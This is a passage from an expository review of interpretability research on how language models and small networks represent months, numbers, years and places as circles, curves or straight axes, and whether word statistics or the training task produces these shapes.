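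On that line, a point at angle θ sits at sin θ. The angles −10 and 10 degrees, on either side of the boundary at 0, are 0.35 apart, while 80 and 100 degrees, on either side of the middle of a half, have the same position. The representation therefore stretches near the boundaries, where the answer changes, and shrinks toward the middle of each half. Brandon and colleagues found the same stretching near the boundaries for the operations "and" and "or", and for inputs on a flat plane.

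The task alone did not determine the geometry. A network with one fewer layer did about as well on the original task using a different arrangement that combined the halving of the circles with the logical step. Among networks with 100 hidden neurons, those with small starting weights folded the circles and gave correct answers for a region of angles left out of training. Those with large starting weights kept a random mixture of all the inputs and failed on that region. These were very small networks with artificial inputs, so the experiments show only that a discrete task can reshape how a network represents a continuous variable.

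### Where the predictions differ

If the computation makes the shape, changing the operation should change the order around the circle, even when the numbers and how often they are paired stay the same. The six nonzero numbers modulo 7 are a good test, because multiplication also pairs them evenly. Repeatedly multiplying by 3 gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 before returning to 1, so multiplication should put the numbers on a ring in that order. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) notes that multiplication modulo a prime has the same kind of Fourier decomposition as addition. Gromov's networks learned modular multiplication, but he found no formula for their weights.

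The explanations also predict different sizes for the waves. Word statistics usually make the slow waves the largest, so neighbours on the scale are also neighbours on the ring. A task on the circle does not favour slow waves. The margin theorem predicts that all waves are used equally, and the circles found by Nanda and colleagues place distant numbers side by side.

A network that only had to add months modulo 12 could use k = 5 as easily as k = 1, since both leave 30 degrees between the right answer and the nearest wrong one. With k = 5, January's neighbours on the ring would be June and August. The rings in language models follow calendar order, which calendar arithmetic alone does not explain. The theory of Marchetti and colleagues suggests how data statistics and the task could together produce this order. If the once-a-year wave is already the strongest in the word vectors, a network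 that learns to add months from them would learn that wave first.

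## Do the data or the task make the shape?

Word statistics and arithmetic can each produce a circle, so finding one in a language model isn't enough to identify its cause. Numbers are useful for separating the two causes because they are common in ordinary text and are also the inputs to sums. Researchers can scramble the numbers in a model's training text, or train a model only on sums, and see what happens to the vectors.

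### Waves in the vectors for numbers

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, examined the vectors for the integers from 0 to 999, each of which is a single token in Llama 3. They put the vectors in numerical order and measured the strength of waves of each period in them. A wave of period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a wave of period 10 follows the last digit. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, newer designs such as Mamba, and the static vectors of GloVe and FastText. The same peaks appeared when they replaced each vector with a single number, the token's frequency in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

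A peak therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything about remainders. To test for that, Fu and colleagues fitted linear probes that predict a number's remainder on division by T from its vector. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A probe that predicts the last digit correctly 87% of the time has a κ of about 85%, and random guessing has a κ of 0. Several networks of 230 to 320 million parameters were trained on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. An *LSTM* is an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. *Residual connections* add each layer's input to its output.

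| System | κ, odd or even (%) | κ, last digit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |
| LSTM | chance | chance |
| Token frequencies alone | chance | chance |

All of these have the peaks. Fu and colleagues call the shared peaks *spectral convergence* and the readable remainders *geometric convergence*.

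### Why a peak is not enough

Their Theorem 1 explains how a wave of period T can be strong even when a probe can't read the remainders mod T. If the numbers are sorted into T groups by remainder, the total power at period T and its harmonics equals the number of tokens times the variance of the group averages. If this power is zero, all the groups have the same average, and a probe fitted by logistic regression, as theirs were, learns nothing. But large power only guarantees that the averages are far apart, and the spread within each group may still be too wide for a probe to tell the groups apart.

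The proof uses vectors with a single dimension:

position of n = A × (remainder of n) + B × (number of whole T's in n)

With T = 10, A = 5 and B = 1, the number 159 sits at 5 × 9 + 15 = 60. So do 600, 551, 502 and six others, one for each last digit. A probe for the last digit must give the same answer for every number at a position, and the 1,000 numbers share only 145 positions, so it can be right at most 14.5% of the time. Yet the wave of period 10 is about 2,500 times as powerful as those of neighbouring periods. With B = 0.03, the power at period 10 is the same, but the numbers ending in 3 lie between 15 and 18 and those ending in 4 start at 20, so a probe can be right every time.

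The LSTM is a real example. Its vectors have more power at period 10 than the transformer's, but they vary so much within each group that the groups overlap. Its best ratio of variance between groups to variance within them is about a hundredth of the transformer's.

### Taking signals out of the text

To find out where the readable remainders come from, Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered data. Some changes limited how much text or how many numbers the model could connect. Another replaced each document's numbers with a run of numbers taken in order from other documents, which kept the sequences realistic but separated the numbers from the words around them. The most severe change replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how often each number appears overall.

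| Change to the training | κ, last digit (%) |
|---|---|
| None (context of 1,024 tokens) | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers can influence one another | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers can influence one another | 53.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| No number can influence another | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers taken from other documents | 28.8 |
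| Every number drawn at random | chance |

The peaks at 2, 5 and 10 remained after every change, including the last, so token frequencies are enough to produce them. Readable remainders also depend on the words around a number and on nearby numbers. The model reached 45.0 from the surrounding words alone, without connecting any two numbers, and 28.8 from nearby numbers alone, when they no longer matched the words, both far below 85.4.

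Word2vec, trained on the same text, scored 29.3. Its vectors have the peaks, but a transformer learns more about remainders, even from documents in which it sees one number at a time. For numbers, then, the word2vec theory explains only part of the structure that a model can learn from text.

The same text also gave different results in different networks. Residual connections helped the LSTM, but making it shallower did not. The transformer scored 85.4 with Muon, a recent training algorithm, and 72.1 with the more common AdamW, but Mamba-2 did slightly better with AdamW. The data make the geometry possible, and the network and its training determine how much of it appears.

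Linear probes read some remainders better than others. In the unaltered transformer, κ was 63.5 for division by 5 and 34.9 for division by 4, and near chance for 3, 7 and 9. The score for 5 looks low, since a number's last digit determines its remainder by 5. But a linear probe has to group numbers ending in 3 with numbers ending in 8 using a single formula, which is harder if the two lie far apart. The vectors can therefore contain the information and still score poorly on this test. In eight existing models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, the scores for 2, 5 and 10 were all above 98. Only DeepSeek-V3 also had a high score for 7, at 84.4.

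Fu and colleagues also tested whether the geometry helps with arithmetic. They continued training two of the transformers on sums of 6-digit and 9-digit numbers, and the one first trained on the original text improved much faster than the one first trained on random numbers. This comparison doesn't show how much the remainders contributed, because using random numbers also removed everything else a model could learn about numbers from text, such as their size.

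### Sums without text

The same team then trained transformers from scratch on only addition. With numbers of up to nine digits, the vectors developed sharp peaks at the expected periods and almost perfect probe scores for 2, 5 and 10, regardless of the training algorithm. With numbers of up to three digits and sums of at most 999, the scores stayed near chance, and the peaks changed with the algorithm and the random starting weights.

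Addition favours periods of 2, 5 and 10 because of how the models split numbers into tokens. They read long numbers in blocks of three digits, so they add 412,700 + 35,600 = 448,300 block by block. The last blocks sum to 1,300, so the model writes 300 and carries 1. Every block of the answer is therefore a sum modulo 1,000, and 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000. The models use one table of vectors both to read numbers and to score possible answers, so this requirement acts directly on the embeddings. If the task includes only three-digit sums up to 999, it favours no particular period, because these sums never wrap round and fit addition modulo 1,000 and modulo 1,111 equally well.

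Fu and colleagues trained models on 6-digit addition with two ways of splitting numbers into tokens. The model that used 3-digit blocks learned the waves and the readable remainders, while the model that saw most numbers as single tokens learned neither.

They also changed the base in which they wrote the numbers. Base 10 gave readable remainders for 2, 5 and 10, base 15 gave them for 3, 5 and 15, and base 16 gave none. They suggest that this is because a remainder by 10 splits into two independent smaller problems. For example, a number ends in 7 exactly when it is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. A remainder by 15 splits into remainders by 3 and 5 in the same way, but a remainder by 16 has no such split. This can't be the full explanation, because the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 formed circles, although 113 is prime and doesn't split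 either.

Text and sums can thus each produce readable remainders for the same periods. Both depend on the decimal system, which determines how people write numbers and how blocks of digits wrap round.

### Presence and value

Prieto and colleagues separated the causes in another way. They first showed that correlations between words can arrange the months in a ring, then gave networks two tasks whose inputs had no correlations. In one, the network received two of the 1,000 most populous US cities and had to choose which of eight compass directions led from one to the other. Each pair appeared only once in the data, so the pairs alone gave no information about which cities are neighbours, such as Seattle and Portland. In the other, the network added numbers modulo 113.

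A network can solve the first task easily if it knows each city's coordinates, because subtracting one city's coordinates from another's gives the direction. The trained network learned these coordinates. A linear probe fitted to some cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98, and the predictions formed a map. In the second task, the embeddings contained the sines and cosines that the angle-adding method needs.

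Prieto and colleagues then tested whether the networks used these directions. They either replaced everything outside the directions with its average, which removed over 90% of the dimensions, or removed only the directions.

| Embedding | Accuracy, city directions | Accuracy, addition modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97.94% | 100% |
| Only the coordinates, or the sines and cosines | 93.16% | 93.99% |
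| Everything else | 22.43% | 3.11% |

Random guessing would give about 12.5% and 0.9%. The few directions account for nearly all of the performance, although the small losses in the middle row suggest that the rest of the embedding helps a little.

Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature. A *presence-coding* feature records whether something is there, such as the word "December", and a linear classifier can detect it. A *value-coding* feature records a quantity, such as latitude or the cosine of an angle, which a linear probe can read off. Presence-coding features form a meaningful shape only if correlations and a shortage of dimensions push them into one. Value-coding features form a shape as soon as one plots two of them against each other. For example, plotting latitude against longitude gives a map.

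The definitions overlap, however. If compression arranges the twelve month words in a ring, a linear probe can read the cosine and sine of the time of year from them, so the ring also counts as value-coding. Prieto and colleagues therefore propose checking the data. If the shape matches which features are active together, as it does for the months in Wikipedia, the likely cause is superposition. If the shape appears even though the inputs are uncorrelated, as with the city directions, the task must have produced it.

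The second half of this test is stronger than the first. Correlations missing from the data can't have caused the shape, but a shape that matches the correlations may also be one the task favours. For example, the map of the United States that Karkada and colleagues found in language models matches the statistics of Wikipedia, so by this test it comes from the data. But a model that also needed coordinates to answer questions about directions would have the same map. Changing the data and retraining, as Fu and colleagues did, takes more work but gives a clearer answer.

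### A circle that the model doesn't add with

Large language models seemed to use a circle learned from text to do calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that moving a day or month to another place on its circle changed the answer to match. They located the circle by fitting a linear map to it from the five leading principal components at the token for the day or month. They took the new position from the calendar rather than from the model's activity on another question, so the intervention couldn't bring in other information. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the question.

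Engels and colleagues also moved the point to positions that don't correspond to any day, at 100 angles and at distances up to twice the circle's radius. In layer 5 of Mistral, the answer depended on the angle. The plane that the sparse autoencoder had found without reference to arithmetic worked nearly as well as the fitted one in layer 8, and far better when they reused it in layer 6. They concluded that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks.

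Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied where Llama-3.1-8B does the addition in questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and in similar ones about weekdays and hours. They searched for small sets of directions at the last token that hold the starting month, the number to add or the answer. A set holds the starting month if copying its contents from another question makes the model answer as if the original question had started from the other question's month. Just before the feed-forward network of layer 18, they could swap the starting month and the number to add with over 95% accuracy. Just after it, swapping the month mostly failed and swapping the answer worked every time, so the model does the addition in that layer.

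Feucht and colleagues found the circle at the month token throughout the layers, but it did not appear reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the addition. At layer 18, the model has an ordinary number instead. When they copied the relevant directions from the sum "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February", the month that corresponds to 14. When they copied from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. This worked in over 60% of cases and never made the model output a month.

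In this experiment, the model also distinguishes, at layer 18, between sums that would share a position on a circle of months, such as 9 and 21, which are both September. When it gave the wrong month, as for "twenty months after October", it had still computed the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of the tests and failed only to convert it to a month.

The numbers at layer 18 lie on circles, but with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal addition. Probes fitted to ordinary sums also steered the answers about months, weekdays and hours, but the team had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that other parts of the vector matter too. The team traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's feed-forward network. Switching these off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that layer left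 it at 86%.

The errors are weaker evidence. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered all the month questions whose answer fell in the same year, but only 55% of those that went past December. A model that rotated a point around a circle should be as accurate on questions that go past December as on those that don't. But Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of the 144 month questions that Engels and colleagues asked it, 78 of which go past December. The wrap-around errors may therefore depend on the question's wording, the scoring method or the model version.

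The two sets of interventions are compatible because they apply to different tokens. Engels and colleagues changed the month at the token where the model reads it, and Feucht and colleagues examined the token where the model adds. Together they suggest that the model uses the circle to identify the month in the question, then converts "August" to 8 and adds in decimal. Twelve well-separated points in any order would be enough to identify the month.

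The weekday circle also seems to work as a set of labels. When Gupta and colleagues moved a point around it at constant speed in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The seven stable regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. The sweep by Engels and colleagues, in which the answer depended on the angle, can naturally be read as evidence of labels too.

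Feucht and colleagues tested one model, and only on questions that count forwards. They don't know how the later layers turn 14 into February, and the circle that appears in layers 22 to 25 could play a part in that step.

### What each cause explains

The statistics of text explain why the months are in calendar order, which neither the labelling nor the decimal addition in Llama requires. They also explain why GPT-2 has the circles even though it can't do the sums, and why the ring survives in static vectors after researchers delete the co-occurrences between months. For numbers, token frequencies explain the peaks, and the surrounding words and numbers explain most of the remainders that can be read out.

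The task explains the shapes that appear when the inputs have no correlations for the model to copy, such as the map learned from compass directions and the circles for addition modulo 113. It also explains why models trained only on long sums learn remainders that depend on the base.

In a large language model, the data and the task probably both contribute. The training text contains many sums, so the decimal circles that Llama uses for addition could come from either, and the experiments on Llama don't separate the two causes. For the months, one could apply the method of Fu and colleagues directly by exchanging month names between documents, retraining the model and checking whether the ring keeps its order. They name calendar concepts as a natural next step but have not tested them.

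## When a quantity becomes a straight axis and when a curve

Text statistics put years and places in order, but researchers seem to disagree about the resulting shape. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded from linear probes that models store time and space linearly, while Modell and colleagues found that the years lie on a curve. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists latitude, longitude and release dates as linear representations, and days and months as circular ones. But the evidence for places and dates comes from probes, and the evidence for days and months comes mostly from plots. A linear probe can detect a quantity that increases along one direction, and a curve can have such a direction and still look bent in a plot.

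### Reading a straight coordinate off a ring

Give each word on a ring a position x between −1 and 1, where the two ends meet. If co-occurrence depends only on distance, the principal components of the vectors are sine and cosine waves of x. A linear probe can therefore read x only if a weighted sum of waves can make a straight line. Fourier's series for x shows that they can:

x = (2/π) × [sin(180x°) − ½ sin(360x°) + ⅓ sin(540x°) − …]

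The slowest sine wave accounts for 6/π², or 61%, of the variation in x. The next two account for a quarter and a ninth as much, respectively. The cosines don't help, because they have the same value at x and −x. A wave that is very small in the embedding can still be useful if it is large enough relative to the noise, because the probe can give it a large weight.

| Components kept (sines and cosines) | Variation in x that a probe can explain |
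|---|---|
| 2 | 61% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 6 | 83% |
| 12 | 91% |
| 20 | 94% |

Progress is slow because x drops from 1 to −1 where the ends of the ring meet, and smooth waves approximate a sudden drop poorly. Numbering the months from 1 to 12 creates the same problem between December and January. The plane of the circle gives the cosine and sine of the time of year exactly, but it explains only 63% of the variation in the month's number.

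Proposition 4 of Karkada and colleagues turns this into a general bound. Keep the r strongest components of the vectors for words spaced evenly on a ring, or on its equivalent in D dimensions, and suppose that no fast wave is stronger than a slower one. If there are many words, some linear probe reads the coordinates with an error (1 − R²) of at most

(6/π²) ÷ ((r/V)^(1/D) − √D/2)

Here V is the volume of a D-dimensional ball of radius 1, which is 2 for a ring and π for a map. The bound for a ring is 12/(π²(r − 1)), so the error falls as 1/r, compared with only 1/√r for a map. An error below 10% takes 12 components on a ring but 112 on a map whose opposite edges meet. Only 12 of those 112 help the probe, because waves that run diagonally across the map carry no information about latitude or longitude alone.

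Karkada and colleagues tested the rate on their static vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. For each r, they ran 100 trials, fitting a probe to 60 randomly chosen years and testing it on 60 others. The training error fell at about the predicted rate. At r = 60, the probe had as many weights as training examples, so it fitted those years exactly, but its error on the other years rose sharply. Penalizing large weights removed this spike.

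The test is weaker than it looks because adding any component, even a meaningless one, lowers the error on the fitted years. The proof also assumes a ring, but the years form a sequence with two ends.

### A line with two ends

On a line, the coordinate has no sudden drop, so a few components can do much better. By Proposition 3, which gives the components for an exponential kernel, the first component is a sine wave sin(kx). The value of k depends on σ, the distance over which the association falls by a factor of e. The share of the variation in x that this one component explains works out as

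6(1 + σ)² ÷ (k² × (1 + σ + σ²k²))

If the association reaches far beyond the line, the component is close to sin(90x°), which rises from one end to the other. If the association is very short-ranged, the component is close to sin(180x°), which rises only in the middle half and falls in the outer quarters, so the years at the ends get the same value as the year in the middle.

| Reach of the association (σ as a share of the line) | First component | Variation in x it explains | Variance of the vectors it holds |
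|---|---|---|---|
| very short | sin(180x°) | 61% | almost none |
| 5% | sin(164x°) | 75% | 10% |
| 50% | sin(116x°) | 95% | 45% |
| 500% | sin(94x°) | 98% | 59% |
| very long | sin(90x°) | 99% | 61% |

The last two columns show how a linear probe can work well even when a plot shows a curve. When the first component gives 99% of the coordinate, 39% of the variance still lies in other directions, and the years form a visible bend. Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that nonlinear probes barely outperformed linear ones is therefore compatible with a curve.

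When the association reaches over half the line, a third component raises the explained share from 95% to 99%, whereas a ring needs about 120 components to reach 99%. If the association between years reached far, the probe's error on years should eventually fall faster than 1/r. Karkada and colleagues report that it falls at close to 1/r, which may mean that the reach is short, or that irregularities such as the kinks at the world wars limit the probe.

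The bend that remains at very long reach comes from the sharp peak of the exponential kernel. Suppose instead that the association between positions x and y falls off as a parabola, 1 − (x − y)²/2. Multiplying out the square gives

1 − x²/2 − y²/2 + xy

Close to its peak, any smooth kernel looks like a parabola in the distance between two positions x and y. Subtracting the average from the vectors removes every term that doesn't involve both positions, leaving a term in xy, the inner product of two points at x and y on a straight line. A quantity therefore lies on a nearly straight axis if its association falls off smoothly and changes little over the whole range. The months and years in Wikipedia don't meet this condition, because an exponential fits their association well.

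### Why a bent curve makes good use of few dimensions

The co-occurrence of number words can't explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line as a curve, because that count never appears in the text. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the curvature to the need to tell neighbouring counts apart.

The model has to distinguish 42 characters from 43 to decide whether the next word fits, and it has to make such distinctions across about 150 counts. If the counts lay along a straight ray, each step would have to be larger than the noise, and the vector for 150 would be far longer than the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale vectors to a standard length before most operations, which leaves only the angles between them, and a straight line spans at most 180 degrees. Giving each count its own dimension would separate them perfectly but use 150 dimensions.

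A curve that winds through a few dimensions is a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping neighbouring values apart. If 150 vectors of length 1 are spaced evenly over a half circle, neighbours are 0.021 apart, and over a full circle they are 0.042 apart. If the vectors instead combine three waves of equal amplitude, with one, two and three cycles, they take up six dimensions and neighbours are 0.090 apart, because the extra cycles make the curve longer while the vectors still have length 1.

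The drawback is interference between distant counts. In the three-wave example, the inner product of two vectors falls from 1 to −0.44 about a fifth of the way round the ring, returns to about zero a little past a third, and then falls again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern *ringing* and found it in the model, where a probe's response to one count drops as the actual count moves away from it, then partly recovers.

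They reproduced the pattern in two ways. They first took a circle of vectors, each similar to its neighbours and at right angles to the rest. This arrangement needs many dimensions, and they kept only the five strongest modes. The result had ripples and ringing, because those modes are the slowest Fourier waves. They then simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The same ripples formed. In three dimensions, the curve resembled the seam of a baseball, as do the loops of colours and dates that Modell and colleagues plotted.

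By this argument, a smaller range of values should need fewer dimensions, and this holds in the model. Two principal components capture 92% of the variance in its count of the characters *remaining* in a line, which Gurnee and colleagues examined only below 40, while the count up to 150 needs six components for 95%. Fourier waves captured at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components. The team attributes this gap to the model representing large counts more coarsely. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, an informal follow-up on open models, also found features that respond most strongly at one position in the line and less on either side.

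These results show that ripples are efficient, but not that training produces them because they are efficient. For the months and years, word statistics give similar ripples without any need for resolution.

### Yes-or-no attributes give straight steps

Many properties of words are categories rather than quantities, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, or whether a title is royal. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) derived the geometry that such attributes produce. In their model, a word is a list of d attributes, each +1 or −1, and every combination of values is a word. They assume that the attributes influence co-occurrence independently, so how often two words occur together, relative to chance, is a product with one factor for each attribute.

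If the two values of an attribute are equally common, its factor is 1 + s when the words agree and 1 − s when they differ, where s is the attribute's strength. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. For words with values a and b, each attribute contributes

constant + γab, where γ = ½ log((1 + s)/(1 − s))

Apart from the constant, the PMI of two words is therefore the inner product of vectors whose entries are +√γ or −√γ. Take royalty with s = 0.8 and gender with s = 0.5:

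king = (1.05, 0.74), queen = (1.05, −0.74)
man = (−1.05, 0.74), woman = (−1.05, −0.74)

King − man + woman gives (1.05, −0.74), the vector for queen. The four words form a rectangle, so the step from man to king equals the step from woman to queen. With d attributes, the PMI table has at most d + 1 nonzero eigenvalues. An attribute with two values has no higher harmonics, so its geometry has no ripples.

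The logarithm matters because, if the vectors factorize the ratio itself, the product also yields modes for combinations of attributes. These modes break the parallelograms as the vectors gain dimensions. Korchinski and colleagues found that vectors from the logarithmic table for Wikipedia did better than vectors from the raw ratios on a standard test of 19,544 analogies.

*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) had already given the exact co-occurrence conditions under which linear analogies hold, and *Analogies Explained* (2019) had proved the linear relationship for embeddings that factorize PMI, with explicit error terms. Korchinski and colleagues also explain which modes carry the analogies and how many dimensions the analogies take.

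They also explain why analogies still work after their direct evidence is removed. The circle of months persists for the same reason. Setting the logarithm to zero for every pair of words that differ only in gender, such as king and queen, changes one entry in each row of a table with 2^d rows. The change has size at most about √(2^d), while the important eigenvalues grow in proportion to 2^d. In simulations with eight attributes, eight-dimensional vectors gave perfect analogies, even for analogies that involved the deleted attribute. In Wikipedia, deleting the matching pairs reduced accuracy only slightly. With many more dimensions, the vectors began to include the modes created by the deletion, and the analogies got worse.

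Analogies also worked well when the model had 12 attributes, noise in every entry and only 15% of the possible words. The model leaves out words with several meanings and attributes that depend on one another, as in a hierarchy.

The same vectors can contain both straight steps and curves. In the extended model of Karkada and colleagues, seasonal words also have attributes such as singular or plural, and the straight steps for these attributes add to the curve. If every seasonal word had both forms, the plurals would form a second ring parallel to the first, shifted by a fixed vector.

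### Scatter around the curve

These calculations give each word one vector, but in a transformer every occurrence of "1969" has its own vector. A probe has to give the right year for every vector in this cloud. Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026), in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, calculated when a single linear formula can do this. They use "manifold" to mean the cloud of responses at one value, not the curve through the values.

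Their measure, *regression capacity*, is the largest ratio of clouds to dimensions at which some linear formula still gives every point in every cloud its correct value, within a set tolerance. When each cloud is a single random point and the tolerance is zero, the capacity is 1, because a formula with as many weights as points can fit any labels. The probe for years at r = 60 is in this situation. The capacity rises with the tolerance and falls as the clouds get wider or spread into more dimensions.

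Slatton and colleagues applied the measure to recordings from the visual systems of macaques viewing objects of varying size and position. The capacity was higher in visual area V4 than in the image's pixels, and higher still in area IT, a later stage of processing. Recovering an object's size would therefore take fewer neurons in IT than in V4.

In the worked examples, the centres of the clouds lie in random directions or are all equally similar, unlike the vectors for years. The measure doesn't depend on this, because for real data it is estimated from the measured clouds, however they are arranged, so one could apply it directly to a language model's vectors for years. The theory also shows that scatter between contexts can make a probe fail even when the underlying axis is straight.

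### A rule of thumb

The type of variable that a family of words describes helps predict the family's shape. An attribute with two values gives a step along a straight line, and several independent attributes give the corners of a box. A cycle gives a ring if neighbouring words are the most strongly associated, and a probe should then be trained to predict the sine and cosine of a word's position on the cycle.

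For a quantity with two ends, the shape depends on the kernel. If the association reaches across the whole range, most of the coordinate lies in the first component, and if it also falls off smoothly, the axis is nearly straight. A short-ranged association spreads the coordinate over many waves and bends the curve strongly.

Vectors with few dimensions keep only the slow waves. Extra dimensions add ripples and usually make the coordinate easier for a linear probe to read, so a high R² from a probe on thousands of dimensions is no evidence of a straight axis. A direct test is to measure how much of the variance of the words' average vectors lies along one direction.

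## From fixed word vectors to the deep layers of a transformer

The theorems about circles, ripples and maps describe static embeddings, but the same shapes also appear in the layers of transformers, where a word's vector depends on its context. The vectors for months form a circle in Gemma 2 2B, and those for star names follow spherical harmonics in Mistral Large 2.

Such findings could support three claims. The weakest is that the shapes in deep layers look like those of static vectors, and plots and Gram matrices support this well. A stronger claim is that both have the same cause, the statistics of word pairs. The strongest is that the theory predicts the deep geometry, so one could calculate the months' positions in layer 20 from a table of word-pair counts. Resemblance alone is weak evidence for the two stronger claims, because a circle can have several causes.

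### Pairs before longer patterns

The order in which networks learn is one argument for a common cause. Karkada and colleagues cite studies by Cagnetta and Wyart, Rende's team and Favero's team, which found that networks learn correlations between pairs of tokens before correlations among larger groups. A transformer would then first learn roughly what word2vec learns and build its handling of context on top of that.

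This makes a common cause plausible, but later training could overwrite the early geometry, and the order in which a network learns things is weak evidence of which layer they end up in. For numbers, pair statistics are clearly not enough to explain what a transformer learns. Fu and colleagues found that a transformer's vectors revealed a number's last digit far better than word2vec's did, although both had trained on the same text.

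### What next-word prediction factorizes

Word2vec learns from pairs of nearby words, while a language model learns to predict the next word from its context, meaning all the words before it. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, identified the table that takes the place of M* in that task. It has a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word follows that context in the training data and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each column's average gives the *centred support matrix*.

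This table is rectangular, so it has a *singular value decomposition* instead of eigenvectors. The decomposition splits the table into patterns, each with one list of numbers for the words, another for the contexts, and a strength called the singular value. Building on an earlier proof by Zhao and others, the paper gives the word vectors as

coordinate k of a word = (the word's entry in pattern k) × √(singular value k)

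up to a rotation and an overall scale. The formula has the same form as the one for word2vec, but the table measures something else. Two words have similar vectors if they can follow the same contexts, whether or not they ever appear together.

Suppose there are twelve contexts, each of which can be followed by any of three consecutive months. The first allows December, January and February, the second allows January, February and March, and so on. Neighbouring months share two contexts, months two steps apart share one, and the rest share none. The table of contexts and months is circulant, so its singular vectors are sine and cosine waves, with singular values of 2.73 for one cycle per year, 2 for two cycles and 1 for three. The months again form a ring, with ripples from the higher-frequency waves.

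In a small experiment, Zhao and Thrampoulidis used sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. They found that single patterns often have no clear meaning, but combinations of signs across several patterns pick out increasingly narrow groups, such as animals, then mammals, then cats.

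The proof needs strong assumptions. Training must continue until the penalty on large weights has become negligible, and the vectors must have at least as many dimensions as there are words. Gemma 2 2B doesn't meet the second requirement, since it has 2,304 dimensions for about 256,000 tokens. The proof also uses the support matrix in place of the table that the vectors factorize. This substitution is proved only for symmetric cases, and experiments support it in others.

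The most serious assumption is that training can give every context any vector, as if each had its own adjustable entry in a list. In real text, nearly every long context occurs only once, so only one word follows it. Two months would then almost never share a context, and months that occur equally often would end up equally far apart instead of forming a ring. A real transformer processes "we went skiing in" and "the snow came in" with the same weights, so it is likely to give them similar vectors. The assumption leaves out this sharing, which may be what lets a model learn the calendar from contexts it sees only once.

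The theory also covers only a model's last step, in which the model compares the context vector with unembedding vectors to score possible next words. That fits the evidence on hierarchies, where the predicted tree was clear in Gemma's unembedding vectors and much weaker in the middle layers.

### "May" in context

Karkada and colleagues ran an experiment whose results their theory cannot explain. They gave Gemma 2 2B each month's name by itself and plotted the twelve vectors at each layer. "May" lay off the circle, as it does in static embeddings, and stayed there through all the layers. When they instead used the prompt "The month of the year is May", and likewise for the other months, the distortion faded through the layers and the circle became rounder.

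One could repair the theory by treating "May" the month and "may" the verb as separate words in the co-occurrence table, much as filtering the occurrences of "may" did for text8. The month would then have its proper place on the ring. This predicts where the vector ends up when the context makes the meaning clear, but not how the layers move it there or how far it moves when the context is ambiguous. Karkada and colleagues leave a theory of this effect to future work. The evidence so far consists of plots for one ambiguous word in one model.

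### Rearranging words within a prompt

A longer prompt can give words an arrangement that has nothing to do with the training text. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a 4 by 4 grid. (This is not the team that studied hierarchies.) They took a random walk on the grid, moving each time to a word beside, above or below the last, and gave Llama-3.1-8B the list of words visited. The model had to continue the list, and any neighbour of the last word counted as correct. For words arranged in a ring, they listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk.

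They averaged each word's vectors over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the leading principal components. As the list grew to 1,400 words, the averages in layer 26 of 32 spread out into the grid. On the ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but on opposite sides in layer 26, as the prompt had arranged them. The grid was wider in the middle than at the edges. Park and colleagues attribute this to the walk visiting each of the four inner words twice as often as a corner. But Karkada and colleagues had calculated that a grid also has distorted edges when its words are associated by distance alone. They suggest that the model computes co-occurrence statistics from the prompt and does something like factorizing them.

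To measure the change, Park and colleagues used the energy of the graph, which is low when linked words have similar vectors. The energy fell as the prompt grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb steeply. They concluded that the model finds the structure first and then uses it to predict. The prompt length at which the steep climb began grew with the size of the graph as a power law.

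Park and colleagues also proved that low energy leads to the familiar shapes. Putting all the words at one point would give zero energy, so the theorem requires the vectors to have at least a set amount of spread in several directions. The principal components of the lowest-energy arrangement are then the smoothest patterns of the graph Laplacian. In Llama, the first two components matched these patterns with cosines of about 0.95 for the grid, 0.94 for the ring and 0.75 for a hexagonal lattice. Park and colleagues hypothesise that a transformer minimises energy, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

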